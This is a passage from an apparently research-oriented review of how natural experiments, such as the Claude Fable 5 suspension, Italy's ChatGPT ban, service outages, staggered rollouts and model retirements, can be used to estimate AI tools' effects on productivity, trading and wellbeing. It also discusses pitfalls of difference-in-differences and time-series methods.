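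The main analysis also gives each change equal weight, so very active developers count for more. When Hua weighted developers equally instead, the estimate rose to 3.7 points, but the interval widened to between −5.5 and +12.9.

Requiring each change to name its model is a bigger restriction, because only about 1% of the merged changes that people made with Claude Code name the model in their descriptions. This wouldn't matter much if the 1% stayed typical, but the suspension may have altered which changes it included. If developers moved their easy tasks to another company's tool in June, the changes that still named Claude would have been harder and less likely to merge, which would exaggerate the benefit of Fable 5. If they moved their hard tasks, that benefit would be underestimated.

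To check this, Hua reran the analysis on every change by the Fable group and a sample of the comparison group, and got an estimate of 0.5 points (interval −2.3 to +3.3). This is only mildly reassuring, because in the larger sample only 14% of the Fable group's changes named Fable 5 during the release, and 2% after its return. If no other changes used it, an effect of 5 points per use would appear as only 0.4 points in this analysis.

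### Fable 5 against its nearest substitute

Most of Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8, which ran in the same tool and cost half as much per word, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Hua therefore estimates the effect of having Fable 5 instead of the next-best Claude model, including any differences in speed and usage limits. That is useful to a developer deciding whether to pay double, but it doesn't show what AI contributes to programming. Italy's ban on ChatGPT comes closer to testing that, because it removed a whole assistant.

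The effect of the government's order is different again. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge separately for it, unless it had enough computing capacity to extend the offer. Even without the order, some subscribers would then have gone back to Opus 4.8, eleven days into the suspension.

Some people may have stopped using Anthropic's models altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 6.7%. The article concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

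The suspension may have contributed, but Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and Z.ai's share would probably have grown anyway. Anthropic's traffic was also higher in that last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out. It was 5.63 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), compared with about 4.6 trillion implied by the article's figures for the earlier week. Anthropic's share fell below its earlier level because other companies' traffic grew faster. Shares of traffic also can't show whether any particular person switched.

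No other study appears to have followed individual users through the suspension. Hua's main analysis includes only changes that credit Claude, so anyone who replaced Claude with GLM would drop out of it. Its results are therefore most informative about developers who kept using Claude.

### What a short withdrawal can say about slow effects

Three days with a model is too short for most effects on skill or loneliness to develop. In the earlier example, where a model adds 1 point of loneliness a month and 80% of the effect lasts into the next month, three days would add about 0.1 points if the effect builds up and fades smoothly. No realistic survey could detect an increase that small, let alone its disappearance during the suspension.

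A withdrawal is more informative when people have used the model for a long time, but it can still miss most of a slow effect. In the example, a person is about 4.7 points lonelier after a year with the model. If they then lose it for 19 days, they end up only about 0.65 points less lonely than someone who kept it. A researcher who took this difference as the model's whole effect would underestimate that effect by about six sevenths.

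Short withdrawals are better suited to studying effects that appear quickly, such as slower work or distress at losing a favourite model. Some people can become attached quickly, and thezvi wrote that three days was enough for many "to learn to love Fable". A withdrawal could also show whether people who lose an assistant phone their friends more that week, though probably not if they can still use another version of it.

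The publicity would seriously confound comparisons of outcomes like mood and trust. *Quantitative Analysis* found that anger at the government on two online forums peaked on the day of the order and then declined over two weeks. Fable 5's users were probably the people who followed the news most closely. If they felt worse in June and better in July, the cause might be the dispute itself rather than the loss of the model. The model's return wouldn't help to separate these explanations, because the dispute largely ended at the same time.

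Researchers also need measurements from before the withdrawal. GitHub records every merge automatically, so Hua could collect the data in November, but researchers can't go back and ask people how lonely they were on 11 June. A panel of users answering the same few questions every week would have provided that baseline, and would provide one for the next unexpected withdrawal.

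## Italy's ChatGPT ban and ChatGPT outages

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after addressing those concerns. Unlike the suspension of Claude Fable 5, the ban removed a whole assistant. It also applied to only one country, so researchers could compare people in Italy with people elsewhere in Europe over the same weeks.

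### Two studies of the same ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the public activity of 36,374 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For each working day, they recorded whether each user produced any output, such as submitting code or closing an issue (a reported problem or request). They then compared the change in Italy with that in the other three countries. They classified developers as less experienced if they had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later.

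| Developers | Working days compared | Effect of the ban on the chance of any output (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced | First two | +2.4 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Less experienced | First four | +1.8 | 0.6 to 3.0 |
| Experienced | First two | −0.1 | −1.6 to 1.4 |
| Experienced | First four | +0.4 | −0.8 to 1.5 |

About 23% of each group produced something on a typical day, so the ban apparently made less experienced developers about 10% more likely to do so at first. Experienced developers' overall output barely changed, but over the four days they became about a fifth less likely to close an issue. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, while experts had been using it successfully for debugging.

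However, most of the effect on beginners came from a fall in the other countries. Over the first two days, the chance of output among less experienced developers fell by 1.9 points in those countries and rose by only 0.5 points in Italy. Over four days, it fell by 2.2 points in the other countries and 0.4 points in Italy. Those days were in the week before Easter, when schools in Austria and most of Spain were on holiday but most Italian schools were still open. If many of the less experienced developers were students or parents of young children, the holiday alone could have produced this result. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran a placebo test on actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as creating a wiki page, and found no effect. But these actions are probably too rare for the test to detect a holiday effect of this size.

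The second study reached the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all. It covered the period from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it, and matched the Italians with similar users abroad. During the ban, Italians' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% interval from roughly −10% to −2%. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2%. More experienced users showed no significant change.

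Bonabi and colleagues also report that access to ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This figure compares the weeks after the ban ended with the weeks before it began. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the comparison is like a placebo test and should have shown almost no change. During the ban itself, knowledge sharing didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that regaining ChatGPT freed time for helping others, but it is unclear why having it before the ban hadn't done the same.

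A holiday may explain this result too. Only the third week after the ban showed a significant rise on its own, and that week included Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy. The analysis adjusts for the number of working days, but many French people also take the following Friday off.

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues suggest that Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study was too short to capture how software development works. That can't fully explain the difference in results, because the two studies disagree even over almost the same days. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week of the ban relative to the week before, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the chance of output rose by about 5% across all developers.

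The choice of outcome doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether people produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much they produced. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions, and beginners' output rose on that measure too.

The comparison countries are a more likely cause, since Austria and Spain appear only in the first study and Portugal only in the second. Rerunning both analyses with France as the only comparison country would help check this. The studies also define inexperience differently, and only the second matched users across countries.

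Neither study observed who used ChatGPT, so both estimate an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of living in a country with a ban. Some people evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped.

Evasion makes the 15.2% fall among novices harder to believe. Suppose 30% of novices had been using ChatGPT for their code and a third of those evaded the ban. The ban would then have stopped only 20% of novices from using it. If that 20% normally produced as much as other novices, their output would have had to fall by 76% to lower the average for all novices by 15.2%.

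To check for evasion, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people had a VPN by then, and got similar results. The early jump in searches casts doubt on that assumption. The researchers also argue that Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already available to people who joined a waiting list.

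The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the ban helped or harmed beginners. It also concerns ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023, when developers copied code from a chat window. Many developers now give whole tasks to AI agents, so a ban today would probably affect them differently.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are much shorter than the ban, but there are more of them. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study retail investors, individuals who trade with their own money. The outages all overlapped with US stock market hours and lasted 101 minutes on average.

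The study divides each outage into five-minute windows and compares each stock's trading in each window with its trading at the same time on the previous five trading days. If ChatGPT failed from 11:00 to 12:00 on a Monday, the study would compare trading in that hour with trading in the same hour on each day of the previous trading week. Matching the times matters because trading is usually heaviest near the market's open and close.

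Retail investors traded 5.6% fewer shares during ChatGPT outages (95% interval roughly 1% to 10%) and made 6.3% fewer trades (1% to 11%). The data don't identify ChatGPT users, so these are averages over users and non-users. According to He's paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT helps investors make better-informed trades, but He's paper concludes that it leads many investors to overreact in the same way at the same time. Part of the evidence for the second conclusion is that the volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5% during ChatGPT outages.

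That fall looks too large for ChatGPT to explain, given that retail investors made only about 6% fewer trades. There were only 21 outages, so several could have happened on quiet days by chance. Every stock went through the same outages, so the 1.56 million observations provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The analysis of trading volume adjusts for each stock's volatility, but a quiet market could still explain some of the fall in trading.

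### Whether outages strike at random

Outage studies depend on the timing of a failure being unrelated to what people would otherwise have been doing. In its incident reports, OpenAI attributes some failures to surges in traffic, and one in February 2025 to a misconfigured internal experiment. The timing of the February failure was close to random from a user's point of view, but a surge in traffic may happen because people are unusually busy.

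Suppose investors normally make 100 trades in a window, and dramatic news would raise this to 110. The news also sends so many people to ChatGPT that it fails, and investors make only 104 trades. The outage prevented 6 trades, but someone comparing that window with the previous days would conclude that it added 4.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers. Among the longer disruptions affecting developers for which the company gave a cause, 19% came from overloaded capacity and 27% from failures at cloud providers. These percentages may not be typical, since 95% of reports gave no cause. A cloud failure can be a problem for research even if its timing is random, because it may also take down other services that people need for their work. The causes of 11 of He's 21 outages are known from incident reports, and include software bugs and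 a power failure. None of these had any plausible connection to the stock market, but the causes of the other ten outages are unknown.

Researchers can't prove that the timing of outages was random, but they can look for signs that it wasn't. One check is to drop outages that coincided with important news. Excluding four outages that coincided with major economic announcements barely changed the results in He's study. Excluding days with news about the company in question also made little difference.

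Another check is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. In He's data, this gave falls of 2.4% in shares traded and 3.6% in the number of trades. Neither was statistically significant, so the study treats the test as passed. But both falls were about half as large as those estimated for the real outages. If trading was already that quiet before the outages and stayed so, ChatGPT's absence would account for only about half of the estimated effect.

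Wu's study examines developers of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records new programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of developers releasing a new trading program fell by 33% (95% interval 8% to 51%). There was no consistent change in the hours before outages began, and adjusting for cloud failures left the estimate almost unchanged. The same developers released about as many programs of other kinds as usual, which makes a general slowdown less likely. Two days later, releases of trading programs were again about a third below normal, so some of the effect appeared after the outage ended.

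Trading programs that were already running mostly carried on as normal during outages, which makes sense because they have to act far faster than a language model can reply. However, forced sales of assets that borrowers had pledged for loans fell to about a quarter of their usual level. Wu does not explain the fall. These sales come in bursts when prices move, and even 156 outages may not be enough to average out chance when an outcome varies this much.

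### Losing a tool and never having had it

An outage shows how much people rely on a service at that moment. It usually takes away every model in the product at once, so it can't show the effect of one model version. People may also just wait for the service to return. If an investor postpones a trade for an hour until ChatGPT comes back, we learn little about how ChatGPT affects their investments over a year.

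An outage, like the Fable 5 suspension, is too short to reveal much of a slow effect on mood, belief or skill. Even Italy's ban, which began when ChatGPT was four months old, would have revealed only part of one. If ChatGPT affected loneliness like the model in the earlier example, it would add 1 point a month, and each point would slowly fade. By the end of the ban, someone outside Italy who had used it since launch would be about 3.4 points lonelier than if they had never used it, but only 1 point lonelier than an equally early user in Italy.

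Losing a tool is also different from never having had it. Suppose a customer service agent handles 10 queries an hour with an AI assistant and would handle 8 if AI had never existed. The assistant's effect is 2 queries an hour. If the agent has forgotten how to work alone and manages only 6 during an outage, comparing output with and without the assistant gives an estimated effect of 4. If the agent has learned good habits from the assistant and manages 9.5 during the outage, the same comparison gives an estimate of only 0.5.

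Some evidence supports the second possibility. According to Wu's summary of research by Brynjolfsson and other economists, customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept most of their gain in speed when it went down. In other jobs, people may have let their old skills lapse. Diaries could help distinguish these cases by recording whether people wait, struggle or manage well during an outage. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries to study knowledge workers who had lost access to language models.

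### Where people go when a service fails

To interpret an outage, researchers also need to know what people used instead, which tracking software can show. On 4 October 2021, a faulty command during routine maintenance took Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet's *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (2026) reports a study, done with Dominik Rehse, of 11,864 Americans and 2,420 people in Spain who had agreed to let software record which apps and websites they used.

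The researchers compared the outage with the same times and days of the week in surrounding weeks. They then divided the change in time spent on each alternative by the time lost on Meta's services.

| Change in minutes per 100 minutes of Meta use lost | United States | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other social media | +7 | +11 |
| Other messaging services | +6 | +12 |
| All device use | −132 | −37 |

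In the United States, people's total device use fell by more than the time they lost on Meta's services, possibly because Meta's notifications normally draw people to their phones, where they open other apps. But the interval for the estimated drop runs from about 97 to 166 minutes, so total device use may have fallen only by the amount of Meta use lost.

People who already used alternatives switched at roughly ten times the rate of those who used only Meta's services. Switching also increased as the outage went on. For every 100 minutes Americans lost on Meta's services, they moved about 1 minute to other social media in the first three hours and 12 in the next three. A shorter outage would have made it seem that Americans had almost no substitute for Meta.

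Over the four weeks after the outage, Meta's share of screen time shrank among its heaviest users relative to light users. The days after an outage can therefore be a poor guide to normal behaviour.

The same kind of tracking could show whether people turn to Gemini, use a search engine or message a colleague when ChatGPT fails. Switching assistants may be easier than switching social networks, because a person's friends don't have to move too. Valet's data record time but not feelings, so researchers would need surveys to learn whether the people who put down their phones felt better.

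Such tracking would also have to account for outages at rival assistants. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down. A researcher who treated that day as an outage of ChatGPT alone might conclude that few people regard Claude as a substitute, when many may have tried it and found it down too. A shared outage is better evidence than a ChatGPT-only one of what people do without any assistant, provided the search engines and other websites they would have used instead were still working.

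## Rollouts that reach some users before others

A staggered rollout gives a model to different groups on different dates, and the groups still waiting show how the early groups would have changed without it. A recession or a national rise in loneliness that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between them.

Suppose everyone's loneliness is rising by 2 points per period. One group of users gets a model in period 2 and another gets it in period 3. The model makes people 1 point lonelier in their first period with it and 3 points lonelier by their second.

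| Average loneliness | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either group, if it never got the model | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| Early group | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| Late group | 40 | 42 | 45 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early group rises by 3 points and the late group by 2, so difference-in-differences gives the correct effect of 1 point. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rollout, which depends largely on why it reached some people first.

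### Customer support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An assistant built on an early GPT model suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. During the study, 1,636 of the staff received the assistant, mostly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21.

The order in which staff got the assistant depended mainly on training. Everyone had to attend a three-hour online session before using it, only two people ran these sessions, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences. Managers chose who attended each session and tried to split teams across sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. As a result, colleagues doing the same job got the assistant on different dates.

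Staff who got the AI model were already better at the job, resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 among staff who never got it. Adjusting only for date and location gave an estimated gain of 0.47 problems an hour. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each person with their own earlier record and allowed for time in the job, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%.

Managers might still have picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers used the date when the first person in someone's team got access, which is less likely to reflect a manager's view of that individual. The estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.55, so there is no sign that managers' choices inflated the main result, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

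The company randomised about 50 staff in an August 2020 pilot, but the researchers had no record of who was in the comparison group, so they could only compare the 22 people who got the assistant with other colleagues. This comparison showed a similar gain but lost most of the benefit of random assignment.

People who joined later may also have used a different version of the model. The effect was similar for early and late joiners, but the 15% figure covers several months of the product, not one model version. The technology is long out of date, though *Generative AI in Action* describes a 2024 Alibaba test in which staff also replied faster with an assistant.

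### Petition writers

Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions, added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada all had it from 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before Australians did. Change.org set the order by country, so keen writers couldn't choose to get it first. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses Australia as the comparison but doesn't explain why Australians got the tool later.

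| Outcome | Effect of access | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median length (words) | +53.6 | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level (school grades) | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days (percentage points) | −2.5 | −6.4 to 1.3 |

The typical petition had been 110 words long, so access made it about 50% longer. Independent raters thought petitions from the period with access were better written and more persuasive, but those petitions did not attract more support.

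These intervals are probably too narrow, because there was only one comparison country. Corpus and colleagues calculated them from variation between months, which wouldn't fully capture something that affected Australia for the whole eleven weeks. For example, Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others responded. The referendum could explain a small change in comments, but hardly the jump in length. A further analysis that added New Zealand and India gave similar results.

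The researchers estimate that the tool wrote just over half of the petitions by people who had it, so the table shows the effects of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it (intention-to-treat effects). People in all four countries could also use ChatGPT, so the study measures what the built-in tool added.

If petitions compete for the same readers, like the job applicants in the earlier example, the gains could cancel out once everyone has the tool. A release to whole countries captures that effect, which a test on a random half of writers would miss. Competition might explain why better text brought no more support. Corpus and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that people may do less to promote a petition they barely wrote.

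The study also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who got the AI tool between their first and second petitions, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second. But the odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times, so the 25% drop is poor evidence that AI did harm.

### Programmers at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two tools that can carry out whole programming tasks. Microsoft staggered access to them. Some divisions and individuals got Claude Code first, from late 2025, and other engineers could try a preview of Copilot CLI before its general release in February 2026.

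However, the main estimate doesn't use that order. It compares engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January 2026 with engineers who never used either. The early users therefore started first largely because they wanted to.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues modelled how the early users' output had varied with the never-users' output over the 461 days before 5 January. They then used the never-users' output after that date to predict what the early users would have done without the tools. Over the next 115 days, the early users merged 24.0% more code changes than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1% (−10.6% to 8.6%).

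The placebo result makes a long-standing difference in trends less likely, but something else could have changed in January. An engineer who began a big project that month had a reason to try the tools and would have merged more changes anyway. The comparison group of never-users also probably includes a disproportionate number of people who moved to jobs with little coding in February, because they had little reason to try a coding tool. Their falling output would lower the prediction and exaggerate the gain.

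Comparing divisions by when they got access, whether or not their engineers used it, would avoid both problems, unless Microsoft chose the first divisions for similar reasons.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the tools. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more changes in the weeks they used it, and those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4% more. Engineers may have used the two tools for different kinds of work, so this doesn't show that Copilot CLI was better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study.

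### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook's rollout is the closest precedent for separating a technology's effect from a social trend. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges, generally the more selective ones first, before admitting the general public in September 2006. The company expanded gradually because it had limited servers and wanted to seem exclusive and to fill its network with people who already knew each other.

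Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a long-running national survey of students. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). They equate this to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The survey did not record who used Facebook, but about 85% of students joined once they could. The estimate also includes any effect on students who didn't join but whose friends did.

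Braghieri and colleagues then calculated how much of the wider rise in severe depression among students Facebook could explain. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students reporting severe depression by about 3 percentage points. That share rose by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019, so Facebook might account for 24% of the rise. This estimate assumes that the effect stayed the same for fifteen years while the site changed and people kept using it. The researchers stress that this is a strong assumption, and their own results suggest that the effect grew with exposure.

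Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, objects that the result relies on comparing universities like Harvard with community colleges. Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect, and groups that differ this much at the start may not have been on parallel trends. Without those colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues reply that those colleges had Facebook the longest, so if its effect grows over time, leaving them out would make the estimate too low.

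The fall from 0.085 to 0.059 is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A separate analysis compares students at the same college on the same date. Those who had been exposed to Facebook for more semesters had worse mental health. This comparison doesn't require parallel trends across colleges, but it does require researchers to separate the effect of exposure from other differences between older and younger students.

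### When the early group becomes the comparison

The standard analysis of a staggered rollout is a two-way fixed effects regression. It gives each group and each date its own baseline, as in Hua's study of the Fable 5 suspension, and estimates a single effect *b* of having the model:

outcome = *a*(group) + *d*(period) + *b* × [has the model] + error

In the loneliness example, the comparison goes wrong in period 3, when the late group receives the model and the only group whose access doesn't change is the early group, which already has it. The late group's loneliness score rises by 3 points and the early group's by 4, so the comparison gives 3 − 4 = −1.

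Two of the early group's 4 points come from the model's growing effect, but the calculation subtracts them as if they were background trend. The actual background trend cancels out, leaving 1 − 2 = −1, although every true effect is positive. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) calls this a "forbidden comparison". With two groups of equal size, the regression averages this −1 with the valid estimate of 1 from period 2, giving an estimated effect of 0.

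In terms of the three true effects, the regression estimates

*b* = (early group's first effect) − ½ × (early group's second effect) + ½ × (late group's effect)

which is 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. Because the second term is negative, a more harmful model can look better. If the early group were 5 points lonelier by its second period instead of 3, *b* would be −1, and the model would appear to reduce loneliness. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that groups who adopt early are the likeliest to receive negative weights, so slow effects are especially at risk.

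An effect that fades produces the opposite error, an overestimate. If the effect starts at 3 and falls to 1, the forbidden comparison gives 3 − (1 − 3) = 5. This error could also arise in studies of programming, since Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a study of the coding tool Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), in which an early rise in output disappeared within a few months.

In the Facebook data, the estimated effect on mental health over time depended on the method. The standard regression showed it staying fairly flat after Facebook arrived, but four methods that exclude forbidden comparisons all showed it growing.

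### A separate effect for each group and date

One of those four comes from Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*. They estimate a separate effect for each group at each date, and compare it only with people who don't have the treatment at that date. For a group that first gets a model in period *g*, the effect in period *t* is

effect(*g*, *t*) = (group's average in *t* − its average in *g* − 1) − (comparison group's average in *t* − its average in *g* − 1)

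Suppose the loneliness example has a third group that never gets the model and scores 40, 42 and 44. The method gives

early group, period 2: (43 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 1  
early group, period 3: (47 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 3  
late group, period 3: (45 − 42) − (44 − 42) = 1

These are the true effects. The researcher can then average them to suit the question, for example by time since access, which gives 1 point at first and 3 points one period later. Callaway and Sant'Anna also give more weight to members of the comparison group who resemble the treated people.

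Without the third group, the method could estimate only the first of the three effects, because everyone would have the model in period 3. The standard regression produces an estimate for that period only by assuming that the effect stays constant.

Discarding comparisons makes estimates less precise. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) cites a large reanalysis of political science research in which newer methods rarely overturned the standard conclusions but usually gave much more uncertain estimates. The methods also agreed fairly well in the customer support study, where the gain appeared almost at once and then stayed roughly level. They are more likely to disagree about loneliness or skill, if those effects build up over months. None of the methods helps if the groups were already on different trends before the rollout.

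### Anticipation, spillover and running out of comparisons

People may react to a release before it happens. Suppose a programmer normally finishes 20 changes a month and a new model has no effect on that. The programmer hears that the model will arrive next month and puts off 4 changes, so they finish 16 in the month before the release and 24 in the month after. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method normally uses the last period before access as the baseline, so it would show a gain of 8 changes. Researchers can choose an earlier baseline, but the first month would still show a gain of 4 because it includes the postponed work.

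The model may also affect people who are still waiting for access. At Microsoft, engineers had about three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week if more than a quarter of the colleagues under their manager's manager had recently used it. This may be because similar people work together, but colleagues who talk about a tool probably also share the scripts and documents they make with it. If waiting colleagues get 0.3 points of a 1-point benefit this way, comparing them with users will give an estimate of only 0.7 points. Facebook's rollout was less prone to this problem because it reached whole colleges and at first connected students only within their own college.

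The comparison also works only until everyone has the model. After that, researchers can't estimate its continuing effect without further assumptions, so the gap between the first and last groups limits how slow an effect they can study. Facebook took more than two years to open to everyone, yet Braghieri and colleagues could estimate its effect for only two semesters after it arrived without using forbidden comparisons. If a model's effect on loneliness built up as in the earlier example, reaching 4.7 points after a year, researchers with an eleven-week gap like Change.org's could measure only about 2.2 points of it.

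### Putting users in a random order

Giving users access in random order would make parallel trends plausible by design. This is most feasible when the company controls access and can't serve everyone at once. The customer support company could have drawn lots for training places within each team and still had enough staff to answer customers. An AI company short of computing capacity could also choose at random which users get access first, but not for an urgent safety fix or when the law sets a different date for each country.

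The company would need to delay access for the later group for as long as the effect takes to develop. If users influence one another, it should randomise whole teams or towns, and enough of them for chance differences to even out. Randomising the order of four countries would help little, because one unusual country could still determine the result.

Change.org may already have the data for a better study. Between April and September 2023, it ran A/B tests of its writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada. Corpus and colleagues had to leave those months out of their main estimates because they didn't know which writers had access. If the company kept records of who did, it could compare writers with and without the tool in the same country over the same weeks. However, it was still changing the tool's instructions at the time.

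## Model changes that reach everyone at once

Companies usually move all their users to a new model within a day or two, which leaves nobody on the old one. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since 13 May 2024, with GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, so many paying customers asked for GPT-4o that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026.

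*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first public reactions, calls the August switch a rare natural experiment. Users didn't choose the date, so it had nothing to do with anyone's break-up or new job. But a natural experiment normally leaves some people's access unchanged, and the switch changed everyone's. There is therefore no comparison group to show how GPT-4o's users would have felt that autumn without the switch.

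Tribbia points out that marketing campaigns and press coverage arrive together with a new version. The August 2025 release also coincided with a user protest. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Someone who felt low that week might have missed the old model's replies, or might have been upset by the eulogy and the angry posts that followed.

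Researchers can sometimes use a rival assistant's users as a comparison group. In February 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to all users. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares 945 American households that had used ChatGPT without logging in with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, with no detectable fall in ordinary web searches. The comparison helps account for events that affect both groups, such as holidays and elections, but Google may change Gemini in the same month, and Gemini's users may differ from ChatGPT's in other ways.

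The retirement in February 2026 did leave a comparison group, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day. Even if losing it had made each of them one standard deviation lonelier, average loneliness across all users would have risen by only 0.001 standard deviations. A company would therefore have to identify these daily users from its logs and survey them separately. Everyone else is a poor match for such devoted users, but OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4.1 on the same day. Comparing daily users of the two models could help separate the effect of losing GPT-4o from the annoyance of losing any favourite model. The survey would have to start before 29 January, when OpenAI announced the retirement date. Some users could also keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, which would shrink the measured effect.

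### A jump or a bend at a known date

When there is no comparison group, researchers have to use the users' own past to estimate what would have happened without the change. In an interrupted time series analysis, they fit a line to the data from before the change, extend it past that date, and measure how far the later data depart from it.

outcome = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × [after the change] + *d* × (time since the change) + error

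The last two terms before the error are zero until the change. After that, *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is the change in slope. If users' loneliness rises by 0.5 points a month before a release and by 0.7 afterwards, with no jump, then *c* is 0 and *d* is 0.2. Ten months after the release, users' loneliness is 2 points above the earlier trend.

The estimate depends on that line being accurate. If loneliness would have risen by 0.6 points a month anyway, half of the 2 points has nothing to do with the model. A longer follow-up gives slow effects time to appear, but it also makes this error grow and lets in more outside events. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) therefore ended its main analysis six months after ChatGPT's launch. It also found a change in 2024–25 but does not attribute it to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit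 in February 2024 and began showing AI summaries above its search results that May.

Adding a second group can remove the effects of some of these outside events. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) gives each group of Stack Overflow users its own starting level, slope, jump and change in slope. An event that affects all the groups equally then cancels out when the groups are compared. But ChatGPT's launch reached every group, so any effect common to all of them also cancels out, and the method shows only whose behaviour changed most.

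### A companion forum after GPT-5

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series to study r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum where over 75,000 members discuss romantic relationships with chatbots, mainly ChatGPT. The researchers collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments and scored the words using a published list that rates each word from 0 to 1 on how pleasant it is and how much control it conveys.

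| Daily average | Slope before 7 August 2025 (per day) | Slope afterwards (per day) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasantness | +0.00017 | −0.00033 |
| Sense of control | +0.00004 | −0.00015 |

The immediate jump was small. If the new slope lasted 100 days, pleasantness would fall by 0.033 and end 0.05 below the old trend line. As a share of the discussion, posts sharing pictures and creative prompts shrank, and reactions to model changes grew.

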